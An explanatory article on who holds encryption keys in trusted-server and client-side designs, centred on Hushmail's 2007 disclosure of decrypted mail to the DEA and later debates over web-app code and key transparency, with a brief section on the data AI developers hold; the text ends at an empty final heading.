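# Trusted-server and client-side encryption: the Hushmail case of 2007 and the keys AI developers hold

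## Who holds the key, and what can they do with it?

Trusted-server encryption and client-side encryption are two ways for an online service to protect what its users write and store. Both make the data unreadable without a key. With trusted-server encryption, the company that runs the service (the operator) keeps the key on its server or receives it briefly, so users have to trust the operator not to use it. With client-side encryption, the user's device encrypts and decrypts the data and never sends the key to the operator.

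Users can easily miss the difference. Hushmail, a Canadian webmail service, had advertised that its own staff could not read users' messages, but in 2007 it emerged that the company had given US investigators readable mail under a court order. AI developers now store far more private conversations, along with internal records and the models themselves. Who has the keys to all this, and what the keys allow, depends mostly on how each system works. A few basic ideas about encryption explain much of it.

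### Keys and passphrases

Encryption turns readable data, called *plaintext*, into unreadable *ciphertext*. A cipher is the set of rules for scrambling and unscrambling the data, and a key is the information the cipher uses to do it. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), starts with the cipher Julius Caesar used, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so that A becomes D. Its key is the number three. AES, the modern standard cipher, uses much harder mathematics and a long random number as its key. The way AES works is public, and only the key has to stay secret.

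Caesar's cipher and AES are both *symmetric*, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. Symmetric encryption is fast and suits someone encrypting their own files. But two people at a distance first have to share the key over a line that somebody may be watching.

Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. Bob publishes his *public key*, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to him. Only his *private key*, which he keeps secret, can decrypt the message.

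Public-key encryption is slow on long messages, so practical systems combine it with symmetric encryption. *RFC 9580*, by Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, describes how this works in OpenPGP, the email encryption standard that Hushmail uses. Suppose Alice writes to Bob. Her software generates a random symmetric key, called the session key, for the message. It encrypts the session key with Bob's public key, encrypts the message with a key derived from the session key, and sends both together. Bob's software uses his private key to recover the session key, which it then uses to recover the message. Bob's private key is a small file, and anyone who obtains it can open every message encrypted to the matching public key.

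Bob will want to read his mail on more than one device, and he may lose a laptop, so many services store his private key for him, locked with a passphrase. A passphrase is too short and too easy to guess to serve as the key itself, so the software first puts it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards. It also mixes in a random value, the salt, which stops an attacker from testing one list of precomputed guesses against all users at once. The output is a symmetric key that locks the private key.

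Designers make the calculation slow on purpose. Hushmail's *Authentication and Encryption Design*, a white paper, gives a count of 2<sup>20</sup>, which in OpenPGP means running about a million bytes through the hash function for every guess. Bob hardly notices the delay when he logs in, but a thief working through a dictionary has to wait through it for every word. Wouters and colleagues now recommend Argon2, which also forces each guess to use a lot of memory. These measures don't protect a very weak passphrase. With a good one, a person who copies the locked private key gains very little, and security then depends on which computer unlocks the key.

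### One message, four arrangements

Suppose Alice's message to Bob reads "Pay Carol 100 dollars" and sits in his mailbox on the operator's server. Four outsiders want to read it: a thief who steals a disk from the data centre, a rogue employee who controls the server, a court that orders the operator to produce it, and an eavesdropper on the network.

The simplest arrangement is encryption in transit only. Alice's device encrypts the message for its trip to the server, which decrypts it and later encrypts it again for the trip to Bob. HTTPS, which protects most websites, works like this. EFF's *What Should I Know About Encryption?* explains that the server's operator sees an unencrypted copy and often stores it. The eavesdropper gets ciphertext and can tell which service Alice is using. The thief, the employee and the court all get the unencrypted message.

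Most large operators therefore add encryption at rest, which covers stored data, and by default they keep the key themselves. According to Google's May 2024 description of its own system, it splits data into chunks and encrypts each chunk with a separate key. It stores that key next to the chunk, but encrypts it with a second key that stays inside a central service called Keystore. A thief who takes the disk gets the chunk and its encrypted key but can't decrypt either. When an authorised Google service requests the data, Keystore decrypts the chunk's key and the storage system returns plaintext.

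This protects the data against more than thieves, because it also limits which engineers can reach it and records each use of a key. But Google owns and manages these default keys, so it can produce plaintext if a court orders it to. So could an employee who managed to act with an authorised service's permissions. Apple's default setting for iCloud, its online storage, is similar for photos, notes and backups. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* says the company keeps the keys in its own data centres so that it can recover data for customers who forget their passwords.

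In trusted-server encryption, the server stores the user's private key, locked with a passphrase that only the user knows. Hushmail's webmail is the standard example. When Bob logs in, his browser sends his passphrase to the server over an encrypted connection. The server unlocks his private key, keeps it in memory for the session, and then, according to Hushmail's *Access to your passphrase and private keys*, discards the passphrase. Between sessions, the operator has only ciphertext and a locked key, so it cannot read Bob's messages.

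The operator can read a webmail user's mail during a session. Hushmail's *Security Analysis* lists webmail users as protected against someone who gets the stored email or the databases, but "not protected" against someone who fully controls the web server while they are reading their mail. A rogue employee would have to either wait for Bob to log in and copy his passphrase, which would also open his older mail, or copy Alice's message as she sends it, since the server receives the text before encrypting it. A court would have to order the operator to capture data it normally discards, not just hand over files. The operator could technically comply, but whether a court may order this is a legal question.

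This design is still common, largely because it is convenient. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers storage in which the customer sends a key with every request and the server removes the key from memory after encrypting the data. Apple customers who have chosen the strictest iCloud setting can still turn on web browser access, which gives Apple temporary use of their keys.

Client-side encryption unlocks the private key on the user's device instead of the server. Proton, a Swiss email service, explains in *How is the private key stored?* that the user's browser generates the private key and encrypts it with the user's password before uploading it. Proton's server stores the locked key, much as Hushmail's does, but never receives the password that unlocks it. Hushmail's iPhone app also decrypts on the device, and the company says the app's users are protected even if an attacker fully controls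 the server during a session. The company says this protection doesn't hold if the attacker already controls the server when the user signs up, because Hushmail generates new keys on the server.

The operator still learns a good deal from metadata, which shows who wrote to whom, when, and how much, but not what they wrote. Hushmail stores message headers unencrypted. Even under its strictest setting, Apple keeps the keys to file sizes, dates and checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Apple cannot use a checksum to see a photo it doesn't already have, but in principle it could use one to confirm that a user has a copy of a known photo.

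The table shows how much of the message's content each of the four would obtain. It assumes a strong passphrase, an encrypted connection throughout, and trustworthy software on Alice's and Bob's devices. The last is a large assumption, since the operator usually writes that software.

| Arrangement | Disk thief | Rogue employee | Court | Network eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In transit only | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
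| At rest, operator's key | Ciphertext | Plaintext, with the right permissions | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Trusted-server | Ciphertext | Plaintext, once a user logs in | Ciphertext, or plaintext if the operator captures the key | Ciphertext |
| Client-side | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

Real services mix these arrangements, sometimes in ways that undo the stronger one. Apple's Messages in iCloud uses keys that only the user's devices hold. But if a user on the default setting also turns on iCloud Backup, the backup includes a copy of the Messages key, and Apple holds the key to the backup. Apple could then read the messages, even though the encryption of the messages themselves has not changed.

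### Reading and altering

The table covers only the power to read data. Altering data is a separate power, which encryption alone does not take away. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a draft written for the internet's main standards body, therefore lists two properties. Confidentiality means that only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message. Integrity means that the recipient can reliably detect a change to it.

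*Hazmat Symmetric Key*, an online cryptography lesson, uses a payment order to show how one can exist without the other. Counter mode, a common way of running AES, uses the key to produce a stream of random-looking bits. The cipher flips each plaintext bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream and leaves the rest alone. Decryption repeats the operation, which flips the changed bits back.

Computers commonly store the "1" in "100 dollars" as 00110001. If the stream at that point is 10100110, the ciphertext is 10010111. Somebody without the key who knows where the amount appears in the message, and guesses that it begins with a 1, can flip the fifth bit from the left, changing the ciphertext to 10011111. Bob's software applies the same stream and gets 00111001, which is the character "9". The order now reads "Pay Carol 900 dollars", and the person who changed it didn't have to decrypt any of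 it. Slides from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, compare how several modes respond to such changes. In counter mode without an integrity check, flipping a bit of ciphertext flips only the matching bit of plaintext, while some other modes garble a whole block.

The usual remedy is authenticated encryption, which adds a short tag computed with the symmetric key. If anyone tampers with the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches, and Wouters and colleagues require OpenPGP software to stop at that point and release nothing. This works against people who lack the key, but anyone who has it can decrypt the order, change the amount, encrypt it again and compute a matching tag. Since Bob's public key is public, a forger can also skip Alice's message and encrypt a new one to him.

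Bob needs a digital signature for that. Alice's software computes a hash of the message and signs the hash with her private key, and Bob's software checks the signature with her public key. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. But the signature is only as reliable as Alice's control over her private key. On a trusted server, the operator's machine holds that key during her session and signs for her, so whoever controls the machine can write in her name as well as read her mail.

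The power to read data can also exist without the power to alter it, and vice versa. An employee with a read-only copy of a database can read all of it but cannot change the original. An operator that cannot read any messages can still delete one, and Bob cannot tell from the signatures on the remaining messages that it is missing.

### What an AI developer holds

A company that runs an AI model holds the prompts that users type or upload and the model's outputs. With many current models it also holds hidden reasoning, which is text the model generates on the way to an answer and the company does not show in full. It keeps monitoring data, which consists of prompts, outputs and signals derived from them, such as a score for likely misuse, that it stores or analyses to catch misuse by users or misbehaviour by the model. It also holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine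 how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company encrypts users' content in transit and at rest. This combines the first two rows of the table. If the operator holds the storage keys, as is usual by default, the encryption protects against an eavesdropper or a disk thief, but the operator can still read the content. In ordinary use the model needs a readable prompt, although special hardware called a trusted execution environment is meant to hide even that from the machine's operator. The effects of reading or altering data also depend on the kind of data. Someone who can read the weights can copy the whole model. Changing an output affects one conversation, changing a monitoring record can hide an incident, and changing the weights can affect every later conversation with that model.

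## What happened at Hushmail in 2007?

In 2007 Hushmail gave the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) readable email from three of its accounts because a court in British Columbia had ordered it to. The company's chief technology officer, Brian Smith, would not discuss the case, but he explained how the service worked. His explanation let outsiders see how Hushmail could open email that it had advertised as unreadable by its employees.

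### The promise and the simpler version

Hush Communications, a company in Vancouver, launched Hushmail in 1999. The original service used client-side encryption. Hushmail's server sent the user's browser a Java applet, a small program that encrypted and decrypted mail on the user's own computer. The server stored the user's private key, locked with a passphrase, but never received the passphrase.

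Hushmail's marketing matched this design. It said that "not even a Hushmail employee with access to our servers" could read a user's encrypted mail, because each message was "uniquely encoded before it leaves your computer". Soghoian quotes these claims in *Caught in the Cloud* (2010), a law-journal article on how governments get at encrypted data.

Some users found the applet slow and annoying to install and run. According to The Register's *Hushmail open to Feds with court orders*, Hushmail responded in 2006 with a version that needed no Java and moved encryption and decryption to its own server. A user of this version typed a passphrase into a web form, and the browser sent it to Hushmail. Soghoian describes this version as the default.

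For these users the advertised promise was false. Their messages left their computers protected only by the HTTPS connection, and Hushmail's server received the full text of each one before encrypting it. Even people who followed the subject could be thinking of the older design. A BBC News columnist, who stopped recommending Hushmail after the 2007 news, described it as a service that downloads a Java program to encrypt and decrypt the mail.

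### United States v. Stumbo

In 2007 the DEA and other US agencies began Operation Raw Deal, a nationwide effort against the underground trade in anabolic steroids and growth hormones. It led to 124 arrests and the seizure of 56 steroid labs, according to DEA's *Operator Of Clandestine Steroid Lab In Compton Sentenced To Three Years* (2011). One of those arrested was Tyler Stumbo, a 23-year-old Californian who advertised on bodybuilding websites and traded as Osoca Laboratories.

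DEA agents posing as customers ordered steroids from Stumbo by email, sent money orders to a mailbox at a UPS Store, and found that the mailbox was his. Stumbo used Hushmail, so the rest of his correspondence was on servers in Canada.

Hush Communications accepted only orders from the Supreme Court of British Columbia, and only for specific accounts. Geist (2007), in *Private Email Not Always Hush Hush*, writes that police forces around the world sent the company requests, and that many gave up when they learned they would need to go through a Canadian court. The DEA went ahead, using a mutual legal assistance treaty between the United States and Canada. Under such a treaty, American investigators ask the Canadian government for help, Canadian officials apply to a Canadian court, and the court issues an order that binds the company.

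In Geist's account, the court ordered Hush Communications to decrypt the emails and send them to the American investigators. The company complied and shipped 12 CDs to California. The Register reports three accounts, while Soghoian writes of three users, who may have had more than one account each. None of these writers quotes the order, so it may have required Hushmail to change its software, or only to produce readable mail by a method of its choice.

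The DEA filed its criminal complaint on 17 September 2007 and arrested Stumbo three days later, with more than eight kilograms of steroids. In January 2012 a federal court sentenced him to 36 months of probation, including 120 days of home detention.

Hushmail's part in the case became a public issue because one of its users read the complaint. On 30 October 2007 the user, writing as Rearden, posted a link to it on a mailing list for cryptographers, in *Hushmail in U.S. v. Tyler Stumbo*. Rearden had noticed that Hushmail turned over three CDs and then nine more. The complaint also said agents had "reviewed" the contents of emails between several Hushmail accounts, which Hushmail would normally have encrypted. Rearden asked, "How did the contents get divulged?" Rearden realized that Stumbo was unlikely to have given up his passphrase under questioning, because the agents had used the emails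 to establish probable cause, the legal grounds for arresting him, and so must have read them before he was in custody.

### How one login opens a whole mailbox

The likeliest answer lies in what happens when someone logs in without Java. Suppose Bob, from the earlier example, uses this version.

1. Bob types his passphrase, and his browser sends it to Hushmail's server over HTTPS.
2. The server puts the passphrase through the slow hash function, together with the stored salt. The result is the symmetric key that unlocks Bob's private key.
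3. Bob clicks on a message. The server uses his private key to recover that message's session key, decrypts the message with it, and sends the text to his browser over HTTPS.
4. The server discards the passphrase and, at the end of the session, the unlocked private key.

Bob's mail stays private from Hushmail only if the login program discards his passphrase, and he has no way to check that it does. To read his mail, Hushmail can change the program so that, for his account alone, it writes the passphrase to a file before discarding it. Bob sees the same login page, his mail opens normally, and the change leaves no trace on his computer.

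Suppose that investigators copy Hushmail's disk on a Monday. The copy contains 400 of Bob's messages, all encrypted to his public key, along with his locked private key. They can do very little with it without his passphrase. If the passphrase is five words picked at random from a list of 7,776, there are about 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possibilities. At a million guesses per second, finding the right one would take around 450,000 years on average.

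On Tuesday a court order arrives and Hushmail changes the login program. Bob doesn't log in on Wednesday, so the server doesn't capture his passphrase. On Thursday he logs in to check one message, and the server saves it. Somebody can now hash that passphrase with the salt from Monday's copy, unlock the private key, and open all 400 messages. If Bob deletes half of them on Thursday afternoon, that removes them only from the server, and the investigators still have them in Monday's copy.

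Later mail is also exposed, even if Bob never logs in again. Anything that arrives on Friday is encrypted to the same public key, so the same private key opens it. Changing his passphrase doesn't help, because the new passphrase protects the same private key, and anyone who unlocked that key on Thursday could have kept a copy. Bob needs a new key pair, but if he creates it through the same server, or types the new passphrase into that server, the new private key is exposed in the same way.

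The people who write to Bob are also affected. Smith explained that either the sender's or a recipient's private key can decrypt a message. If Alice uses the Java applet and Bob doesn't, Bob's passphrase opens everything she has sent him. Her passphrase remains safe, but that protects only her correspondence with other people.

This method works only if Bob logs in after the change. If he had abandoned his account on Sunday, Hushmail could not have opened his old mail this way, even under a court order.

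Whoever captures the private key can also write in Bob's name, though none of the accounts of the Stumbo case suggests that anyone did this. The power to alter matters in the case because an operator captures a passphrase by altering the program that handles the messages, not the messages themselves. The operator can then read the mail.

### Smith's emails to Wired

In November 2007, Kevin Poulsen, a reporter at Wired, emailed questions to Smith. In a reply dated 5 November, which Soghoian quotes, Smith began by saying that only a sender's or recipient's private key could decrypt the messages stored on Hushmail's servers, and that only the right passphrase could unlock a private key.

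Smith's "key point" was that in the version without Java, the server performs the operations on the passphrase and the private key. Users had to place "a higher level of trust in our servers" in exchange for not having to install Java. In a passage quoted by The Register, he told Poulsen that this might clarify things when considering "what actions we might be required to take under a court order". He added that when Hushmail complied with an order, it required that its actions not affect any user the order didn't name.

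Smith never said that Hushmail had saved Stumbo's passphrase, but he probably brought up court orders at that point because they had something to do with the server's access to passphrases.

In the Java version, the applet came from Hushmail's server, so the company could send one user an altered copy that passed the passphrase back. Smith acknowledged that the applet's extra security was "not particularly relevant, in the practical sense, if an individual account is targeted". Hushmail had already included this attack in its published list of threats, where it noted that a user's computer could contain "evidence of the attack", presumably the altered applet. That would make the attack easier for the user to detect than a change on the server, if the user had some way of checking the applet.

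Ryan Singel reported the story for Wired on 7 November. A day later, in *Hushmail CTO interviewed*, Markowitz (2007) told the cryptographers' mailing list that he too understood Smith to mean that a court could order Hushmail to supply a hacked applet to a user of the Java version, and that the company would comply.

### What is still unconfirmed

Smith's explanation fits the Stumbo case so well that people have treated it as an account of the case. Singel wrote only that the government "seemed to" have compelled Hushmail to store the suspects' passphrases or keys. Three years later, Soghoian stated as fact that Hush modified its product to capture three suspects' passwords, but his footnote to that sentence cites Singel's article, including the words "seemed to". He was more cautious about which version the suspects used, attributing to media reports the claim that they had chosen the one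 without Java.

Markowitz pointed out that Hushmail could have done this in more than one way. It could have saved a suspect's passphrase at the next login and handed it over along with the stored mail. Or it could have saved unencrypted copies of whatever the suspect sent after the order arrived, which would have given the DEA only new messages. Geist writes that the DEA's case rested on hundreds of encrypted emails stored on Hushmail's servers, and that the court ordered the company to decrypt them. If he is right, the first method, or something close to it such as saving the unlocked private key, is much more likely.

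We can't infer much from the number of CDs. Twelve CDs can hold about eight gigabytes, far more than a few hundred ordinary emails take up. The emails may have had large attachments, the CDs may have been mostly empty, or they may have held other records too. On seeing the number, Rearden first asked what logs Hushmail kept and for how long.

Before Smith's emails came out, Howe (2007), posting in the same mailing-list thread as Rearden, suspected a keylogger instead, a program or device that records what someone types. The DEA had used one not long before. According to Schneier's *Federal Agents Using Spyware*, a federal judge allowed a DEA agent to sneak into an office in Escondido, California, and install a keylogger because the suspects there used both PGP and Hushmail. A keylogger gets the same passphrase as a modified server, works against the Java version too, and needs no help from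 the operator.

But if the DEA had obtained the passphrases this way, Hushmail would only have had to supply ciphertext, and Geist and The Register both report that it supplied readable mail. Neowin's *Hushmail turns out to be anything but* reported that Hushmail had been giving the American authorities its users' keys, but the other accounts don't support this. Handing over keys would have been more serious than handing over readable mail, because an agency that has someone's private key can decrypt later messages without going back to the company.

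Jerry, another member of the list, hoped that the method would come out before trial, since prosecutors generally have trouble hiding how they obtained their evidence. Soghoian's 2010 article still relied on what Wired had inferred in 2007. Smith accepted that an altered applet was possible, as did Hushmail in its documentation, but none of these accounts reports that the company ever sent one to anybody.

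### Zimmermann's defence and the new security page

Some people on the mailing list thought Hushmail had been dishonest from the start. John Levine called it "kind of a scam", arguing that in its normal configuration it was just webmail with a long password. He also said the applet was pointless because Hushmail generated its users' keys and knew them. The cryptographer Jon Callas corrected him about the keys, writing that in the classic Java version Hushmail did not generate them and held them only in encrypted form.

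The next day Levine conceded that the applet probably worked, but made a better argument. Levine said that people who signed up got plain webmail by default, and that nothing in the sign-up process told them Hushmail could read their mail and would hand it over in response to a subpoena. Callas replied that Hushmail's help pages described each version and its vulnerabilities very well. He could not imagine why anyone would use the version without Java, but he didn't think that made it a scam.

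They were talking about different pages of the same website. Hushmail did disclose the weakness in a technical comparison, which Singel's article also mentions. But a new user would already have seen the promise about employees in the marketing, and could easily sign up without opening a help page about Java.

The best-known defence of the company came from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, the program on which the OpenPGP standard is based. He also sat on Hush's advisory board, so he wasn't neutral. In a Wired interview published on 19 November and quoted by Soghoian, Zimmermann said that using encryption "doesn't give you a talisman against a prosecutor". He said that a government can compel a service provider to cooperate, and that Hushmail was "not a sovereign state" and it would be "suicidal" for its business to ignore court orders.

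Zimmermann was surely right that a company in Vancouver has to obey a court in British Columbia, but this doesn't answer the complaint Rearden had made a few days earlier, in the same thread as Markowitz. Rearden recalled that Hushmail had always said it would comply with court orders, but that mail encrypted with PGP would then be available only in encrypted form. In Rearden's view, Hushmail broke this assurance with two decisions. It introduced a version that exposed the passphrase to its servers and made that version the default, and later it modified its systems to collect plaintext during the short time when it was available. The court order can explain only the second decision, because Hushmail made the first on its own.

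Rearden also worried about people who had never used Hushmail. Someone who wrote to a Hushmail user with ordinary PGP software on their own computer could not know whether the recipient's passphrase was safe, and Rearden thought the PGP community should now assume that no Hushmail user's passphrase was. Only three accounts are known to have been affected, so this assumption overstates what happened. It makes more sense as a precaution for senders with a lot to lose, because they cannot tell which accounts an order covers.

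Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called Hushmail's approach "a textbook example" of balancing privacy against the needs of the police. He gave two reasons: the company insisted on a court order before it disclosed anything, and it fully informed the public about how well its services protected them. There is good evidence for the first, but the second is hard to reconcile with the marketing that Singel quoted or the sign-up process that Levine described.

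By 22 November 2007, Hushmail had revised its security page to warn users that the Supreme Court of British Columbia could compel it to treat a user named in an order differently from everyone else and to compromise that user's privacy. In such a case, Hushmail wrote, the attacker "could be Hush Communications, the actual service provider". The company did not withdraw the version without Java, and its webmail still works in much the same way.

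### Was it a backdoor?

People often call what Hushmail did a backdoor. The word usually means a secret way in that somebody builds into a product in advance, to use later against anyone who has the product. A good example, which Soghoian also discusses, is TOM-Skype, a version of the calling and messaging program Skype for the Chinese market. Skype had said that its filter discarded messages with banned phrases and did not send them anywhere. In 2008 researchers found that the program was sending copies to servers in China, along with information identifying the sender and recipient. In two months the servers had stored more than 166,000 messages from 44,000 users.

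Hushmail introduced its version without Java because users disliked the applet, and its help pages explained the version's main weakness, so the version was not a backdoor in this sense.

Soghoian uses the word "backdoor" more broadly, for any feature a company adds solely to violate its customer's privacy, even if a court ordered it and it affects only a few people. A login program that saves three suspects' passphrases would qualify. He compares it to the Java Anonymous Proxy, a German tool for browsing the web anonymously. In 2003, under a court order, its developers added a function to record visits to one website and made all their users install the new version without telling them why. Users found the function because the source code was public. Hushmail's users would not have been able to find such a change this way, because the program that handled their passphrases ran on the company's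 server.

This broader definition has some merit, because a change like this is secret and makes the service work against the person using it. But whether Hushmail's conduct meets the definition depends on how the company got the emails, which nobody has confirmed. The company added a feature if it rewrote its login program, but not if an administrator used ordinary maintenance tools to copy an unlocked private key from the server's memory. The DEA would have received the same emails either way.

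"Targeted passphrase capture" is a more accurate name for what probably happened, because it doesn't suggest that Hushmail left every account open to the police. But in 2006, more than a year before the DEA's complaint, Hushmail had chosen to start receiving the passphrase of every user of the simpler version. After that, it could read any of these users' mail by making a small change to its own server and waiting for the user to log in again.

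## Does decrypting on the user's device solve the problem?

Decrypting on the user's device solves only part of the problem if the operator also supplies the program that does the decrypting. Hushmail's original Java version never sent Bob's passphrase to the server, so the company couldn't capture it by changing the server's login program, but it could still do so by changing the applet. Every encrypted service that people use through a web page has this weakness, and browser makers have only recently started to build a remedy.

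### The operator supplies the program

Bob's browser downloaded the applet from Hushmail's server when he opened the site. If the server sent him an altered copy, HTTPS would give no warning, because it only checks that the download came from Hushmail's server and that nobody changed it on the way. The server could identify Bob by a cookie or his IP address and send everyone else the genuine applet. Since the applet also signed his mail, an altered copy could be used to sign messages he hadn't written.

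Dai (1999) pointed out this problem in June of the year Hushmail launched. In *hushmail security*, a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, Dai wrote that users had no protection against a rogue applet. Hushmail had published the applet's source code, the human-readable text that a compiler turns into a program, but users could not tell whether the applet they downloaded came from that source. Dai suggested that Hushmail sign the applet and let users compile their own.

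Two days later, a user posted a message to the list from a home-compiled applet. This took some effort because, as anon3054 (1999) explained in the same thread, Hushmail's server put a new session number and key into the web page at each login, and a home-compiled applet needed both. Users would also have to recompile the applet whenever Hushmail changed it.

Schneier (1999), in *Web-Based Encrypted E-Mail*, doubted that signing would be enough. Browsers of the time trusted about a dozen certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for who owns a signature, and any of them could issue a forged certificate. Hushmail was considering a program to check the applet automatically, but users would have to download that program too. Schneier pointed out that they would then face the question "how do I trust the verifier" instead of how to trust the applet. He still thought Hushmail was a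 reasonable implementation of the idea, though he preferred PGP. He also listed the servers' location in Canada as a possible weakness, because of legal attacks.

Zimmermann suggested hashing the applet the browser had received and comparing the result with the hash of the genuine applet. But Bob would have to get the genuine hash from somebody other than Hushmail, since a server that sends him a false applet can also show him a matching hash. He would also have to check at every visit, before typing his passphrase, and look up a new hash after every update, which very few people would keep doing.

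### What the applet changed all the same

In Wired's emails with Hushmail, *Journalist's query* (Poulsen and Smith, 2007), the two men disagreed about how much protection the applet gave. Smith first wrote that a user of the Java version might be able to detect an attack with the browser's "view source" command. Poulsen objected that the tampering would be in the compiled Java code, which the command doesn't display. Smith agreed, but said that the command would at least show whether the page used the applet. He maintained that a user could detect an attack in principle, even if nobody could practically check every time. Poulsen had also asked whether Hushmail had ever been obliged to send an altered applet, but Smith's reply did not answer that question.

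Smith thought the applet was more useful against bulk collection, because it made it "less necessary to take us at our word" when Hushmail said it did not collect everybody's data. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose users properly check the applet at one login in a thousand. If Hushmail sends an altered applet only to Bob, who logs in three times, the chance that a check catches it is about 0.3%. If it sends the altered applet to 10,000 users who each log in once, the chance is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or more than 99.99%. In the version without Java, users had no applet to check, so they could not catch either attack this way.

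The calculation assumes that the server can't tell who will check. *Source Code Transparency*, a proposal by Daniel Huigens of Proton, points out that a server could send a clean program to security researchers and a different one to its target.

### Programs that users install

Smith told Poulsen that web-based email would never be as secure as GnuPG, a free OpenPGP program that people install on their own computers. If Bob uses GnuPG with an ordinary mail account, his mail operator doesn't supply the encryption software, so a rogue employee there can't replace it and gets only ciphertext. The program also stays the same from day to day, and Bob can keep the installation file for somebody to examine later.

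Bob still has to update the program, because people keep finding security holes in old versions, and each update is a chance to replace it. Someone who controlled both the developers' signing key and the download server could send him an altered version. This is harder than altering a web page, because the opportunities are rarer, the attack involves people who have nothing to do with his mail, and it leaves a file on his disk.

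### Kobeissi's analysis of ProtonMail

Proton's webmail works much as Hushmail's applet did, but uses JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, instead of Java. Kobeissi argued in *An Analysis of the ProtonMail Cryptographic Architecture* (November 2018) that most ProtonMail users had never had end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message.

In its own specification, Proton assumed that any mail server might eventually be compromised. Kobeissi (2021) reasoned in the revised version of the analysis that a compromised server could send Alice a web app that copied her private key, and she would have no way to detect it. Even if Alice had used only the phone app for years, a single login through a browser could give the server her key. Whoever controlled the server could then decrypt all her earlier mail and impersonate her from then on.

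Kobeissi considered the phone apps much safer. Proton signs each numbered release, Apple or Google signs it again, and new code arrives only with an update. Users can check whether they have the same file as everyone else. Because a separate company distributes the app, Proton would also struggle to give one person a different version. Proton could still hide code in the normal release that acted only on Alice's account, but every user would then have a copy of that code as evidence.

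Kobeissi recommended that Proton either withdraw its web app or claim end-to-end encryption only when both sender and recipient use the mobile apps. He also wanted it to stop storing users' private keys, even if encrypted with the user's password. In his tests, Proton accepted "1" and "iloveyou" as passwords, and anyone who obtained the database could quickly guess passwords like these.

Proton replied that the criticism applied to every web app, including those of WhatsApp, Wire and Threema, and that people had known about the problem since before Proton Mail existed. It believed users needed a web app, though it also offered installed apps. It promised to adopt code signing for web apps as soon as the standards matured. It preferred to recommend strong passwords and let users decide.

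Proton did not dispute that the attack would work, and Kobeissi did not accuse Proton of ever sending anyone altered code. They disagreed mainly about what Proton could fairly promise. Proton was right that the problem wasn't specific to its cryptography. But in 2018 it said on its website, "we don't have the technical ability to decrypt your messages". That was too strong a claim for web users, much like Hushmail's promise about its employees. In its threat model, still online in October 2026, Proton warns that an intruder on its servers could send bad encryption code to browsers, but it doesn't discuss doing so itself. Kobeissi's claim about "the majority" of users is uncertain, because Proton published no figures on which apps people used and he relied on anecdotal evidence that most used the web app.

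Proton's own staff were working on the problem. In a 2020 talk, *Building a Web App that Doesn't Trust the Server*, Huigens explained that users still had to trust the code and the public keys that the server sent them. At the time, they could run their own copy of the web app and compare keys by hand. Huigens called these solutions "highly manual" and presented plans to automate both checks.

### Signatures, builds and public logs

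Signed releases stop an attacker who can replace a file but doesn't have the developer's signing key, such as someone who breaks into a download server. But the developer can sign a special version for Bob as easily as the normal one. Subresource integrity, a related browser feature, lets a web page give the expected hash of a script that it loads from another company's server. The browser won't run the script if the hash doesn't match. This protects Bob from the other company but not from the operator, which writes the page and can change the hash.

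Reproducible builds let people catch a developer who publishes honest source code but ships a different program. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because compilers can add details such as dates and folder names. If the developer removes these differences, anyone can compile the source and check that the result matches the released program byte for byte. In 2008, Slashdot's *Is Hushmail Still Safe?* passed on a claim, still unconfirmed, that Hushmail's encryption program no longer matched its published source. Such a check could have settled the question. But a researcher can only check the copy they have, and Bob may have received a different one.

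A public log of released code makes it harder for the operator to secretly send Bob an altered version. The operator records a hash of every version in a log from which nobody can quietly remove an entry, and Bob's browser runs only code whose hash is in the log. To attack Bob alone, the operator would have to log the altered version, and researchers could find it there. They would still need to read the code to recognise it as malicious.

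Huigens's proposal aims to detect malicious code, possibly after it has run, and relies on the risk of exposure to deter operators. That deterrent should work fairly well on a company that depends on its reputation, but an intruder may not care if someone finds the altered code a week later, since a single login may already have exposed the whole mailbox.

An attacker might also try to get around the log by taking over a website, withdrawing it from the scheme, serving malicious code and then enrolling it again. Rosenberg's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, a 2025 article for the internet company Cloudflare, proposes a waiting period, for example 24 hours, during which browsers would refuse to run unlogged code from the site. A site could also log 100,000 versions at once, too many for any auditor to read, and send Bob one of them. Rosenberg would make proofs of logging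 expire after perhaps a week, which limits how many old versions a site can still serve. This still doesn't guarantee that everybody sees the same version at the same moment.

### Swapped keys

An operator can also read Alice's mail without changing her software. When she writes to Bob, her app asks the server for his public key. A dishonest operator can make the server send a false key instead, one for which the server has the private key. Alice's app encrypts the message with the false key. The server decrypts the message, encrypts it again with Bob's real key and passes it on. If the server also gives Bob a false key for Alice, it can change "100 dollars" to "900 dollars" and sign the new message so that Bob's signature check succeeds.

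Users can prevent this by comparing keys in person or over another channel. Proton lets them save a key they have checked, and its apps then warn them if a different key appears. But as Proton notes in a white paper, an anonymous source writing to a journalist may have no other channel.

Key transparency automates the comparison. The server keeps a permanent record of which public key belongs to which account. Meta (2023) described this method when it introduced it for WhatsApp, and the messaging service Signal added its own version in August 2026. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, explains that Bob's app regularly looks up his entry, so it would notice a false key. Two outside auditors, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits, check that Signal doesn't show Alice one record and Bob another. Alice can also look up Bob's key, but only if she has his phone number.

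These checks will eventually expose a swapped key, but perhaps not before Alice has sent her message. They also don't show whether somebody has taken over Bob's account.

Proton launched its version of key transparency in November 2023, according to Schwartz's *Blockchain not crypto* (2023). In October 2025, Proton's *What is Key Transparency?* still described it as a beta feature that worked only in the web app. The web app is an awkward place for the check, because a server that swapped a key could also send Alice a version of the app without the check.

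### Checks inside the browser

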